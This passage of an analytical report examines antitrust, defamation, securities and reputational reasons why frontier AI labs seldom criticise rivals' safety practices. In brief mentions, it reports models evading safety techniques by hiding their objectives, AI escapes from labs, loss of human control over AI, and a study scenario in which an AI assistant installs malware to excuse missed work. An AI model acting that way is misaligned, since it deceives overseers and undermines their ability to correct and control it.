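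Similar statements do not prove an agreement between labs. In July 2025, Barak of OpenAI and Marks of Anthropic both criticized xAI for not publishing a system card, and their arguments overlapped. But two researchers who notice the same omission can easily reach the same conclusion on their own.

### Labs exchange unpublished safety information

Labs that exchange safety information privately are also acting together. Felstead lists future prices, product strategies and customer data as the most sensitive information competitors can share, because knowing it makes it easier for them to avoid competing. Safety information can accidentally reveal some of these details. If Alder tells Birch that its biological tests will finish on March 3, Birch can guess roughly when Alder's next model will go on sale.

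Felstead still expects most safety collaboration, including testing each other's models and sharing incident reports, to survive a legal challenge. Such exchanges have benefits that a court could weigh, and they don't stop anyone from releasing a product.

He is much more worried about an agreement to pause development, because the labs would be limiting output, which courts normally condemn per se. In his 2026 article, he adds that a pause works only if labs make firm commitments, verify them and punish cheating, and that each of these features helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

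A private exchange can also limit public criticism. Before Alder shows Birch its unpublished test results, it will want Birch to promise not to publish them. Like the baker's promise, this one is limited, and the exchange might not happen without it. If Alder also asked Birch never to criticize its safety practices, whatever Birch learned and wherever it learned it, that promise would be broader than the exchange needs. Regulators have objected to such promises before.

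### Labs agree not to criticize each other

In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, made two trade associations outside the technology industry drop bans on criticizing competitors. One of them, the California Association of Legal Support Professionals, had more than 350 members, who delivered court papers, copied documents and searched records. According to the FTC's *Analysis to Aid Public Comment*, the association's code of ethics included the rule "Never discuss the bad points of your competitor." Under the code, it was also unethical to charge less than one's normal rates to win another member's client, or to offer a job to another member's employee without first telling that member.

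The National Association of Residential Property Managers had over 4,000 members. Its code said they "shall refrain from criticizing other property managers or their business practices" (Federal Register, 2014). The association could reprimand, suspend or expel members who broke the code.

In its complaint, *In the Matter of National Association of Residential Property Managers, Inc*, the FTC treated the association as "a combination of its members", though the association might have argued that it was a single organization setting its own rules. The FTC alleged that the association's code harmed consumers partly by restricting truthful comparative advertising. To the FTC, honest criticism of a competitor is a normal part of competition, and customers lose when competitors agree to give it up.

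The FTC approved the final order against the legal support association by 4 votes to 0 in April (FTC, 2014) and the one against the property managers by 5 to 0 in October (FTC, 2014). Each association had to stop restricting what its members said about competitors, although it could still forbid claims it reasonably believed to be false or deceptive. Each also had to publish a notice about the change and train its leaders in antitrust law. The orders last 20 years, until 2034. Two other associations, for music teachers and singing teachers, settled with the FTC at about the same time, but those cases concerned poaching students.

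These orders show how the FTC regards a ban on criticism, but a court might rule differently. Both associations settled without admitting a violation, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right. The agency also relied on Section 5 of its own statute, which forbids "unfair methods of competition", rather than on the Sherman Act. In a statement about the first settlements, the FTC (2013) did call restrictions of this type exactly what the Sherman Act was meant to combat, but its examples were restrictions on competing for customers, cutting prices and recruiting employees, and it did not mention criticism.

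The Frontier Model Forum's published entry criteria don't include a promise not to criticize other members' safety practices. If the Forum required one, it would clearly resemble the property managers' code. The labs could argue that the promise would make them more willing to tell each other about accidents, but after the engineers' case they would have to explain how it affects competition, not just safety. It is hard to see how customers would choose better if they heard less about the products' dangers. A narrower rule against false accusations would be much easier to defend, because the FTC's orders allow one.

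### Silence without an agreement

If each lab has separately concluded that criticizing rivals is not in its interest, the labs do not violate Section 1 by staying quiet, even if each expects the others to do the same. Companies in a small industry watch each other closely and often end up behaving alike. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* for the point that such tacit coordination is not in itself a violation.

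An investigator would look for signs of a deal. Suppose Alder's chief executive texts Birch's and offers to stop posting about Birch's system cards if Birch stops posting about Alder's security. If Birch's chief executive accepts, their silence, which was lawful without a deal, could become an antitrust case, even if nobody drew up a contract.

No deal of this kind between frontier labs is publicly known, though one made over the phone would leave few traces. The silences described above have simpler explanations, such as Anthropic's own break-ins. Amodei's September essay did not propose a truce either, since he published it openly and asked his competitors for more outside scrutiny.

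### Why lawyers discourage contact

Antitrust law affects the labs' dealings with each other even where it probably does not forbid them. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, reports that employees of some leading developers often blame in-house lawyers when explaining off the record why the labs don't collaborate more. It quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without official guidance these lawyers were unlikely to allow "any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". The article's two writers developed a legislative proposal on the subject and support the bill now before Congress, so they have reason to emphasize the obstacle. They acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit collaboration.

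The lawyers have reason to be cautious, because a company that loses a private antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal agencies see no problem. A researcher who wants to call a colleague at another lab about a newly discovered weakness may have to wait for a lawyer to review the facts, and a busy researcher may not bother. The call would mostly benefit the public, but the company would have to pay for a lawsuit.

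In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which lawyers could consult to see how the agencies would judge joint projects. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), the agencies said that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became chair, voted against the withdrawal.

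The loss was mostly of reassurance. Under the guidelines, a collaboration was presumed lawful if its members held no more than 20 percent of the market. Joint research was also presumed lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that either "safety zone" would have helped the frontier labs much. There are so few of these labs that a useful collaboration would often include most of the market.

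In 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into whether to write new guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market policy groups were among those who asked them to address AI safety, but by August the agencies had issued no guidance on it. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had said he was open to "creative solutions" but that his division was monitoring collaboration between AI companies and would crack down on any that was unlawful, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

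The Frontier Model Forum has given the most specific public account of this caution. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American labs accuse Chinese competitors of doing this on a huge scale, and they could probably detect it better by sharing information. Yet Meserole said the Forum's members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify it, and they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security quotes this testimony as evidence that the law deters useful cooperation. The testimony is persuasive on that point because the members had a common interest in stopping the practice, so rivalry alone doesn't explain their hesitation.

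But Meserole was describing conversations among competitors. In his testimony, he gave no reason why Google, for example, could not publish its own opinion of Meta's safety tests.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to remove some of this uncertainty, and two House members joined them. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* is modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without fear of an antitrust suit.

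The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where it seriously threatens national security
- substantial help in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
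- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates one of these dangers
- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

Companies could share information about these risks or help each other address them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. Allowing such agreements would remove the biggest legal obstacle to a joint pause. Before any agreed delay, the companies would have to give the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The public would have no right to see these notices.

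To qualify for the protection, a company would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of its action serving any other aim. It would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned. The bill's protection for information exchanges would not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. The attorney general could ask a court to stop even a well-meant collaboration if it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A cautious lawyer might hesitate over the burden of proof, since companies seldom do anything for only one reason. For example, a lab that delays a model for safety may also welcome the extra time to improve it.

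The bill does not mention public criticism. To defend a promise not to criticize each other under the bill, labs would have to present the promise as an exchange of information, as assistance, or as a limit on developing or releasing AI, and it is none of these. A lab that wants to criticize a rival on its own doesn't need the bill, because Section 1 already leaves it free to do so.

The exemption's best chance of becoming law was as part of the annual defense bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version in the bill earlier in the year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. In early December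 lawmakers were still debating the bill's contents, and it was unclear whether the exemption would survive in the final text.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies made a more ambitious request when they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration called this "moat-digging", which implies that the companies wanted to keep smaller competitors out. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in 1978, when it rejected "conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers" as a way to protect the public from dangerous products.

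### OpenAI says it needs no waiver

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three companies had already been in contact for several weeks, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal. Lehane cited airlines as an industry whose companies help each other with safety.

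Lehane's remark is hard to reconcile with years of complaints about antitrust law from the labs, including OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers may have become bolder, or the three labs may have been discussing only plainly lawful topics, such as testing methods. Lehane did not say whether they had talked about delaying models together, which Felstead considers the riskiest kind of safety agreement. Lehane also had a political reason to sound unconcerned about antitrust law, because a company that asks for an exemption can be accused of trying to shield itself from competition. His statement is therefore weak evidence that a coordinated slowdown would be legal.

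A company that is comfortable talking to two of its closest competitors for weeks can hardly believe that antitrust law forbids it to publish a blog post criticizing one of them. Its lawyers may object to the post for other reasons, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act gives them much more reason to worry about the talks.

The pattern of criticism in 2025 and 2026 also counts against an antitrust explanation. Chief executives criticized Anthropic by name for being too cautious, but they almost never publicly accused a named rival of not being cautious enough. Section 1 does not distinguish between these complaints, so a lawyer who feared that accusing a rival of too little caution would break the law would have had to object to the criticism of Anthropic as well. Barak's hesitation is further evidence against the antitrust explanation, because he seemed worried about appearing biased, not about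 breaking the law.

Some lawyers may nevertheless give simpler advice than the law requires. An employee in a training session could easily confuse "don't talk to competitors" with "don't talk about competitors" and may avoid both. This could explain some of the silence among junior staff. But the examples of lawyers' caution in Felstead and Just Security all concern cooperation between labs, and neither source describes a lawyer using antitrust law to stop public criticism.

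Antitrust law more likely leaves critics less informed. If lawyers keep researchers at different labs from talking, each researcher has to judge a rival from its published documents. Barak, for example, could not tell whether xAI had done any safety training. Easier contact might have let him ask, but it might also have made him less willing to post, since people who rely on a rival's confidential help have a reason to be polite about that rival.

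## What other legal risks does a critic run?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to a lab that criticizes a rival while acting alone, but the rival can still sue over what the lab said. Suppose a lab called Alder writes that its rival Birch "published no safety tests for its new model" and that Birch "is reckless". Anyone can check the first claim by looking for the tests. The second is a judgement, and two people who agree on all the facts may disagree about it. American law gives Alder more freedom to make the second claim than the first, while European advertising law does close to the opposite.

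### Three lawsuits Birch could bring in the United States

The details vary between courts and states, but these are the main elements.

| Claim | What Birch must prove |
|---|---|
| False advertising (Lanham Act, Section 43(a)) | Alder made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising or promotion across state lines. It tends to deceive a substantial part of its audience, is likely to affect what they buy, and has harmed or probably will harm Birch's sales or reputation. |
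| Trade libel | Alder told others something false and factual that disparages Birch's product. Alder knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and Birch lost a specific amount of money. |
| Defamation | Alder told at least one other person something false and factual about Birch that damages its reputation. Alder was at least negligent. If Birch is a public figure, Alder must have known the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. |

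The Lanham Act, a federal statute, is the most dangerous of these for Alder because Birch doesn't have to show that Alder knew the statement was false. A court can order Alder to stop making the statement and to pay up to three times Birch's losses. In the other two claims, "recklessly disregarded" applies only if Alder seriously doubted the statement and published it anyway. A famous AI company suing for defamation would probably have to prove this, because it is prominent in the public debate about AI safety.

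If Birch published no tests, Alder's first sentence is true, and that is normally enough to win. But a true statement can still mislead, and some readers will take "published no safety tests" to mean that Birch didn't run any. Under the Lanham Act, Birch would usually need a survey showing that many readers understood the sentence this way. Alder could protect itself by adding that it doesn't know what Birch tested privately, much as Barak did when he wrote about xAI. It should also date the claim, because Birch may publish its tests later.

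"Birch is reckless" is harder to sue over because no court can measure it. Judges in false advertising cases dismiss vague praise and blame as "puffery". In a case brought by Pizza Hut, an appeals court ruled in 2000 that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was not by itself a statement of fact. Defamation law requires a little more care. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a case about a newspaper column implying that a wrestling coach had lied under oath, that calling something an opinion does not protect it if it implies a false fact. Alder is therefore safest if it gives its reasons for calling Birch reckless, so that readers can judge for themselves. "If you knew what we know about Birch, you would call it reckless too" is riskier because it implies facts that Alder has not disclosed.

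By this standard, the remark with the most legal risk in 2025 and 2026 was Amodei's statement, in a memo to his staff, that Altman's public statements were "straight up lies". It resembles the accusation in *Milkovich*, and it was not about a safety practice. Altman's comparison of Anthropic to a seller of bomb shelters was plainly an exaggeration. Marks took little legal risk when he called xAI's release "reckless", but more when he implied that xAI had done nothing to assess its model's safety, because that could be false. Even then, xAI would have had to prove that he doubted the claim when he posted it.

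A lab that publishes tests of a rival's model has some extra protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug company sued over a journal article that favoured a competitor's treatment for premature babies with breathing problems. The appeals court held that conclusions about a disputed scientific question are closer to opinion than to fact, as long as the data behind them are not made up. Alder could probably rely on this ruling if it published the results of its 400 requests to Birch's model and explained how it chose them. Its position would be weaker if it used the results in an advertisement saying "Birch is unsafe" and left out the method.

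The line between advertising and public debate is uncertain, especially in California, where most of the big labs are based. In the 1990s, Nike answered accusations about working conditions at its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. The state's highest court ruled in 2002 that these could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled. A lab's essay comparing its own testing with a rival's might raise the same question, even if it never asks anyone to buy anything.

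Birch would also have good reasons not to sue. To show that Alder's statement was false, it would have to produce evidence about its own safety work, and Alder could demand internal emails and test results that Birch never meant to publish. The lawsuit would spread the accusation to many people who missed the original post. A case can also take years. When *Consumer Reports* wrote in 1970 that instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room", Bose sued for disparagement, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1984.

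California has a procedure for quickly dismissing lawsuits over speech on public issues, but it excludes some factual claims that a business makes to customers about a competitor to win sales. An outside critic of Birch can therefore often get a weak case dismissed more cheaply than Alder can.

### Europe's rules on comparing products

The EU's directive on comparative advertising (2006) allows a company to compare itself with a competitor if the comparison is objective, concerns features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative", and does not mislead people or denigrate the competitor. In an advertisement by Alder, "Birch published no safety tests" could meet these conditions if it is accurate and the missing tests are typical of how the two companies behave. "Birch is reckless" would probably fail because nobody can verify it and it denigrates Birch. A court can also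 require Alder to prove its factual claims, whereas in an American Lanham Act case Birch would have to disprove them.

Leaving out Birch's name may not help. The directive covers advertising that identifies a competitor "by implication", and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2007 that referring to a type of product can be enough if the public can tell which company is meant. That case concerned a Belgian brewer that compared its beer with champagne. If Amodei's complaint about "some AI companies" had appeared in a European advertisement, how the directive applied would have depended on which of those companies readers could identify.

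The directive applies only to advertising, and national law covers most other statements. France's highest civil court ruled in 2019 that even accurate information can unlawfully discredit another company's product. The speaker is not liable if the matter is of general interest, the statement has a sufficient factual basis, and the wording is measured. AI safety is surely of general interest, so Alder's first sentence should be lawful in France, but "reckless" might not count as measured. In England, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a company suing for libel must show serious financial loss, but the defendant must prove that a factual statement is true.

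### Drug companies that attacked a rival's product

Competition authorities in Europe have fined dominant companies for misleading people about rivals' products. In October 2024 the European Commission fined the drugmaker Teva €462.6 million for protecting Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis medicine, from competition. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission issues first fine for abusive patent game playing and disparagement*, the Commission objected to two related practices: misusing patent procedures to extend the drug's protection and systematically disparaging the safety and effectiveness of rival drugs. The fine covers both, so it is impossible to say how much Teva would have been fined for disparagement alone.

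Teva targeted Synthon, the only other company with an authorized drug in Europe containing the same active ingredient. The Associated Press (2024) reports that Teva spread information that health authorities had contradicted. Teva aimed the campaign at healthcare professionals and at public and private health institutions, according to Stibbe's *If you have nothing nice to say…Teva fined heavily for abusive conduct*. The Commission dated the infringement in Germany, Spain, Belgium and Czechia from February 2015 to February 2024 (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Teva said it intended to appeal.

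The law firm Stibbe notes that legal privilege does not protect communications with in-house lawyers in EU competition investigations. If Alder's in-house lawyer writes in an email that a post about Birch "should scare off their customers", the European Commission may read the email.

An earlier French case shows how a company can mislead people with accurate statements. In 2013 the French competition authority fined Sanofi-Aventis €40.6 million over Plavix, its drug for preventing blood clots. Its sales staff told doctors and pharmacists that generic versions used a different salt of the active ingredient and lacked approval for one of the drug's uses. Both points were accurate, but neither meant the generics were less safe or effective. The authority found the company had used them to create doubt, and the French courts upheld the decision.

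The equivalent in AI would be Alder telling hospitals, month after month, that Birch had published no system card, while knowing that Birch had given equivalent results to a government testing institute. But the cases depend on the company being dominant, which EU law usually presumes at a market share above 50 percent. With OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all competing closely, it is unclear whether any lab dominates the market for frontier models. Drug regulators had also already judged the rival medicines safe and effective, so the authorities could compare the companies' claims with an official finding. No regulator has approved frontier models in a similar way. Cooley's *A Rising EU Antitrust Enforcement Tide* (2024) notes that the Teva decision leaves questions about where legitimate competition ends, and a cautious lawyer in Brussels might advise a large lab not to discuss rivals' safety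 practices at all.

### Speaking during a share offering

A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time has another reason to be careful. Until it has publicly filed a registration statement, the Securities Act of 1933 forbids it to offer the shares to the general public, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interprets "offer" broadly. An interview that raises interest in the company may count even if nobody mentions shares. After the filing, executives may discuss the offering aloud, but written offers must follow the rules for a prospectus, the official document for investors.

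The rules still let a company keep publishing ordinary factual information for its customers and announce the planned offering in a bare notice. Anthropic (2026) published such a notice on June 1, when it confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. The notice included neither a price nor the number of shares. A chief executive's new attack on a competitor's safety would fit less easily into these exceptions, since investors could read it as a reason to prefer shares in the critic's company.

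If a company breaks the rules, the SEC can delay the offering and buyers may be able to demand their money back. Google faced this risk in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders just before its shares went on sale. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus and warned investors that it might have to buy back shares. Anthropic had more to lose. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

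OpenAI may be in this position for much longer. It announced its own confidential filing on June 8 and said that it had not settled on a date and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and postponed the offering until 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

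These rules may have made both companies' public statements milder after June 2026, but they didn't silence anyone. In September, while Anthropic was still under the stricter rules that apply before a public filing, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which described OpenAI's accident in detail. In October, Altman criticized the idea of a single lab controlling AI. Labs also held back from criticizing rivals before the offerings.

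### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its filing public on October 26. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also wrote that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

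Anthropic was much less specific about other labs. It listed "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" among the risks to its business, even if its own models did not cause the incident. The wording would cover another accident like the break-in at Hugging Face, but it does not suggest that any particular competitor is likely to have one. The safety warnings that reporters highlighted are about Anthropic's own models or AI in general.

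Securities law gives a company more reason to disclose its own risks than to criticize a rival. Investors who lose money can sue a company over a false statement or an important omission in its registration statement, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A long list of its own possible failures therefore protects Anthropic. An accusation against OpenAI would give Anthropic little protection and add another statement that it might have to defend in court.

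Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business. In its IPO filing, Anthropic also told investors that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This suggests that its lawyers saw a risk in talking about safety even without mentioning a rival.

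### No known lawsuits over safety criticism

No frontier developer is publicly known to have sued a rival, or threatened to, for criticizing its safety practices. There is also no known ruling on such a dispute from the National Advertising Division, an American industry body that hears companies' complaints about each other's advertisements and is cheaper than going to court. Threats often stay private, though, and a letter from a rival's lawyer might deter a critic precisely because outsiders never hear about it.

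The labs have had opportunities to sue each other for false advertising. In February 2026, soon after OpenAI announced plans to put ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots that show ads. Altman called the commercials dishonest, which is roughly what a false advertising claim alleges, but he made his complaint on X rather than in court.

Fear of a lawsuit probably affects the form criticism takes. It may be one reason none of the prominent cases is an official company statement naming a rival. Such a statement is the easiest kind to treat as advertising, and the company has the most money to lose. Fear of a lawsuit may also explain some of the vague wording, although vagueness offers less protection in Europe.

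Defamation law explains the choice of subject no better than antitrust law does, since calling a rival too cautious carries about the same legal risk as calling it too careless when both are opinions based on stated facts. It also doesn't explain why rivals stayed silent after the break-in at Hugging Face, when they could have relied on OpenAI's own admission. Limits on speech before a first share sale don't explain why executives at Google, Meta and SpaceX avoided the subject, because Google and Meta had been public companies for years and SpaceX had completed its offering in June.

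## What would a lab gain or lose by criticizing a rival?

A lab that could lawfully criticize a rival may still lose more than it gains by doing so. It may win some of the rival's customers, but it may also make people more suspicious of every AI company, including itself, and the rival may retaliate.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose Alder is thinking of publishing a true statement that Birch released a model without testing it for biological risks. The numbers here are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars or anything else a lab values.

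Birch loses 10 from the statement. Alder gains 4 of this from customers who switch, and the rest goes to other labs or to nobody. Alder loses 3 because some readers conclude that AI is dangerous whoever makes it. Birch also has an even chance of retaliating, for example by publicizing holes in Alder's security. Alder would lose 6 if that happened, or 3 on average. Alder's expected total is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, so it stays silent.

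Now suppose Birch is clearly much more careless than the other labs, so readers blame Birch and not the industry. Suppose also that Alder has little to hide, so it would lose only 1 from retaliation.

| | Ordinary rival | Outlier, and a critic with little to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Customers won | +4 | +4 |
| Lost trust in the industry | −3 | −0.5 |
| Retaliation, at a probability of 0.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
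| Total for the critic | −2 | +3 |

Alder now publishes. Either change alone would have raised its total only to +0.5, and a cautious executive might not bother for so little.

Neither sum includes the benefit to the public. If Alder's warning led Birch to fix a flaw that might have killed people, Alder's total would still be −2. And Alder would get its +3 even if the missing test made no difference to anyone's safety, as long as customers cared about it.

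Real executives may place some value on the public's benefit, since many say they went into AI to make it safer. If Alder's leaders valued that benefit at 3, they would criticize even an ordinary rival. A lab that cares about the public can still stay silent if it doubts that criticism would change the rival's behavior.

### How silence can last without a deal

Sometimes an attack helps the attacker immediately but hurts it later. Suppose Alder gains *g* once by attacking Birch, but Birch then attacks Alder every year, and Alder loses *l* each time. If neither attacks, neither gains or loses anything. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight Alder puts on next year compared with this year. *δ* is low if Alder is impatient or expects one of the two companies to be gone soon.

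Alder's later losses add up to *l*(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …), which equals *lδ*/(1 − *δ*). Alder holds back if this is at least as large as *g*, and rearranging gives the condition

*δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*).

If *g* is 1 and *l* is 2, the threshold is one third, so Alder will hold back even if it cares about next year only a third as much as about this year. The two labs don't need to discuss this, because each only has to expect the other to retaliate. American antitrust law generally doesn't prohibit this kind of silence without an agreement.

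The result depends heavily on Birch's willingness to retaliate for ever. If Birch would retaliate only once, the threshold rises to one half. If Birch has almost nothing damaging to say about Alder, so that *l* is 0.1, it rises to about 0.91. Meeting the condition makes lasting silence possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each lab expects the other to attack anyway, neither expects silence to protect it. This may be roughly where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in the spring of 2026.

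The condition also suggests why labs find it easier to refrain from criticism than from racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. In a race, *g* is very large because a lab that kept going while the others paused might win the whole market. If *g* is 10 and *l* is still 2, a lab will keep its word only if it weights next year at 0.83 or more. A lab would gain far less from a blog post criticizing a rival's system card, so it could give next year less weight and still refrain.

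Labs with little to lose by criticizing rivals should be the most outspoken. The head of a small European AI company fits that prediction, having accused OpenAI and Anthropic of a "big lie" about safety, but one example is weak evidence of a pattern.

### Does one company's failure hurt the others?

In other industries, a company's failure often harms innocent competitors, though the harm varies widely in size. For the Volkswagen scandal, economists have separated what competitors gained in customers from what they lost in trust.

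In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting about 500,000 diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Nobody had accused BMW, Mercedes-Benz or Smart, but their sales fell too. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that damage to the shared reputation of German carmakers cut the three brands' annual American sales by 34.6 percent, while customers who abandoned Volkswagen raised them by 11.0 percent, for a net loss of 23.5 percent. The paper separated the two effects using surveys in which buyers named their second-choice car.

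The German companies had advertised "German engineering" for years, so they had helped create the reputation that Volkswagen damaged. Labs that publish similar safety frameworks and describe themselves in similar words may also have created a shared reputation. If so, a scandal at OpenAI would hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt xAI, which has never marketed itself mainly as cautious.

In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Borah and Tellis (2016) also found that nationality mattered in car recalls. They followed online discussion of 48 models made by Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler. According to a summary by the University of Washington (2015), they tracked more than 1,000 websites daily for 18 months and used software to measure the tone of the posts. When Toyota recalled a car, people also began complaining about Hondas and Nissans that had nothing wrong with them. Complaints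 about Chrysler, an American brand, fell, and its sales rose for a while. The spillover was stronger from a dominant brand to a weaker one than the other way round.

The complaints reduced an innocent company's market value by an average of $7.3 million over six days, which is tiny for a big carmaker. The effect on sales looks more serious. The American Marketing Association (2017) reports that a 1 percent rise in concerns about a rival model was associated with a loss of $3.8 million in monthly sales revenue.

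If the AI industry works like the car industry, American labs should be more willing to criticize Chinese labs than each other. In February 2025, for example, Amodei told the *ChinaTalk* podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons. He has not said anything so specific in public about an American lab's tests.

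The harm to competitors can also change over time. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) used the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations to study 92 accidents at American chemical and refining plants between 1980 and 2000. It measured how far other companies' shares fell below their expected value in the five days after each accident. Before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed at least 3,000 people, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. After Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1 percent.

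In the late 1980s the chemical industry set up Responsible Care, under which companies opened their plants to visitors and told their neighbours about the dangers. After that, an accident at one company caused negligible losses to others. Barnett and King found that the programme reduced the harm that accidents at member companies did to other companies, and suggest that openness was the reason. Earlier studies had found that members cut pollution no faster than other companies. The industry may therefore have protected its reputation without becoming much safer.

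The two researchers rely on an idea that King, Lenox and Barnett proposed in 2002. Companies share a "reputation commons" when outsiders judge one company by what another does, mostly because they cannot tell good companies from bad ones. AI labs fit this description well because outsiders see so little of their safety work. But this lack of information also gives labs a reason to criticize each other. If Alder explains convincingly what Birch did wrong and how a careful lab avoids it, readers have less reason to distrust both.

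### What people conclude from one bad AI

People seem quick to generalize about AI. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments with American participants, 720 in the first and 684 in the second. Participants read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. Some were told that the assistant was an AI and others that it was human. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or downloaded ordinary software.

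They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to behave immorally. In the first experiment, the bad act raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. These two increases did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

In the second experiment, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its misbehaviour raised the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, but when Ezal was human, the rating of humans in general rose only from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people think of AIs as much alike but know from experience how much humans differ.

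Longoni and others ran 13 earlier experiments, with over 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An algorithm's mistake lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than an official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials.

These experiments support the idea that the industry loss in Alder's calculation is large, but they concern AI systems, not the companies that make them. A reader can decide that all chatbots are untrustworthy and still prefer Claude to Grok. If trust in every lab falls equally, no lab loses customers to another, and the damage comes from people who use less AI or vote for stricter laws. The participants also gave their opinions right after reading a made-up story, and those opinions may fade.

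Competitors sometimes gain from a company's disgrace. Koester's *Competitive Effects of Rival Firms' Negative Tax News*, which used records of consumers' purchases, found that sales fell by 8.3 percent at companies with severe bad news about their taxes and rose by 8.2 percent at unaffected competitors. Shoppers presumably saw the tax affairs as one company's choice, not as a flaw in the whole industry's products. An *E. coli* outbreak at the restaurant chain Chipotle in 2015 also improved the reputations of similar restaurants nearby, though only while people remembered it.

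The frequent escapes and break-ins in 2026 seem more like the chemical accidents, because they happened at several labs and were partly caused by the technology. Publishing a system card is a choice, so a missing one seems closer to the tax news. This difference may be another reason that researchers criticized xAI over its documents while nobody at a rival lab denounced OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

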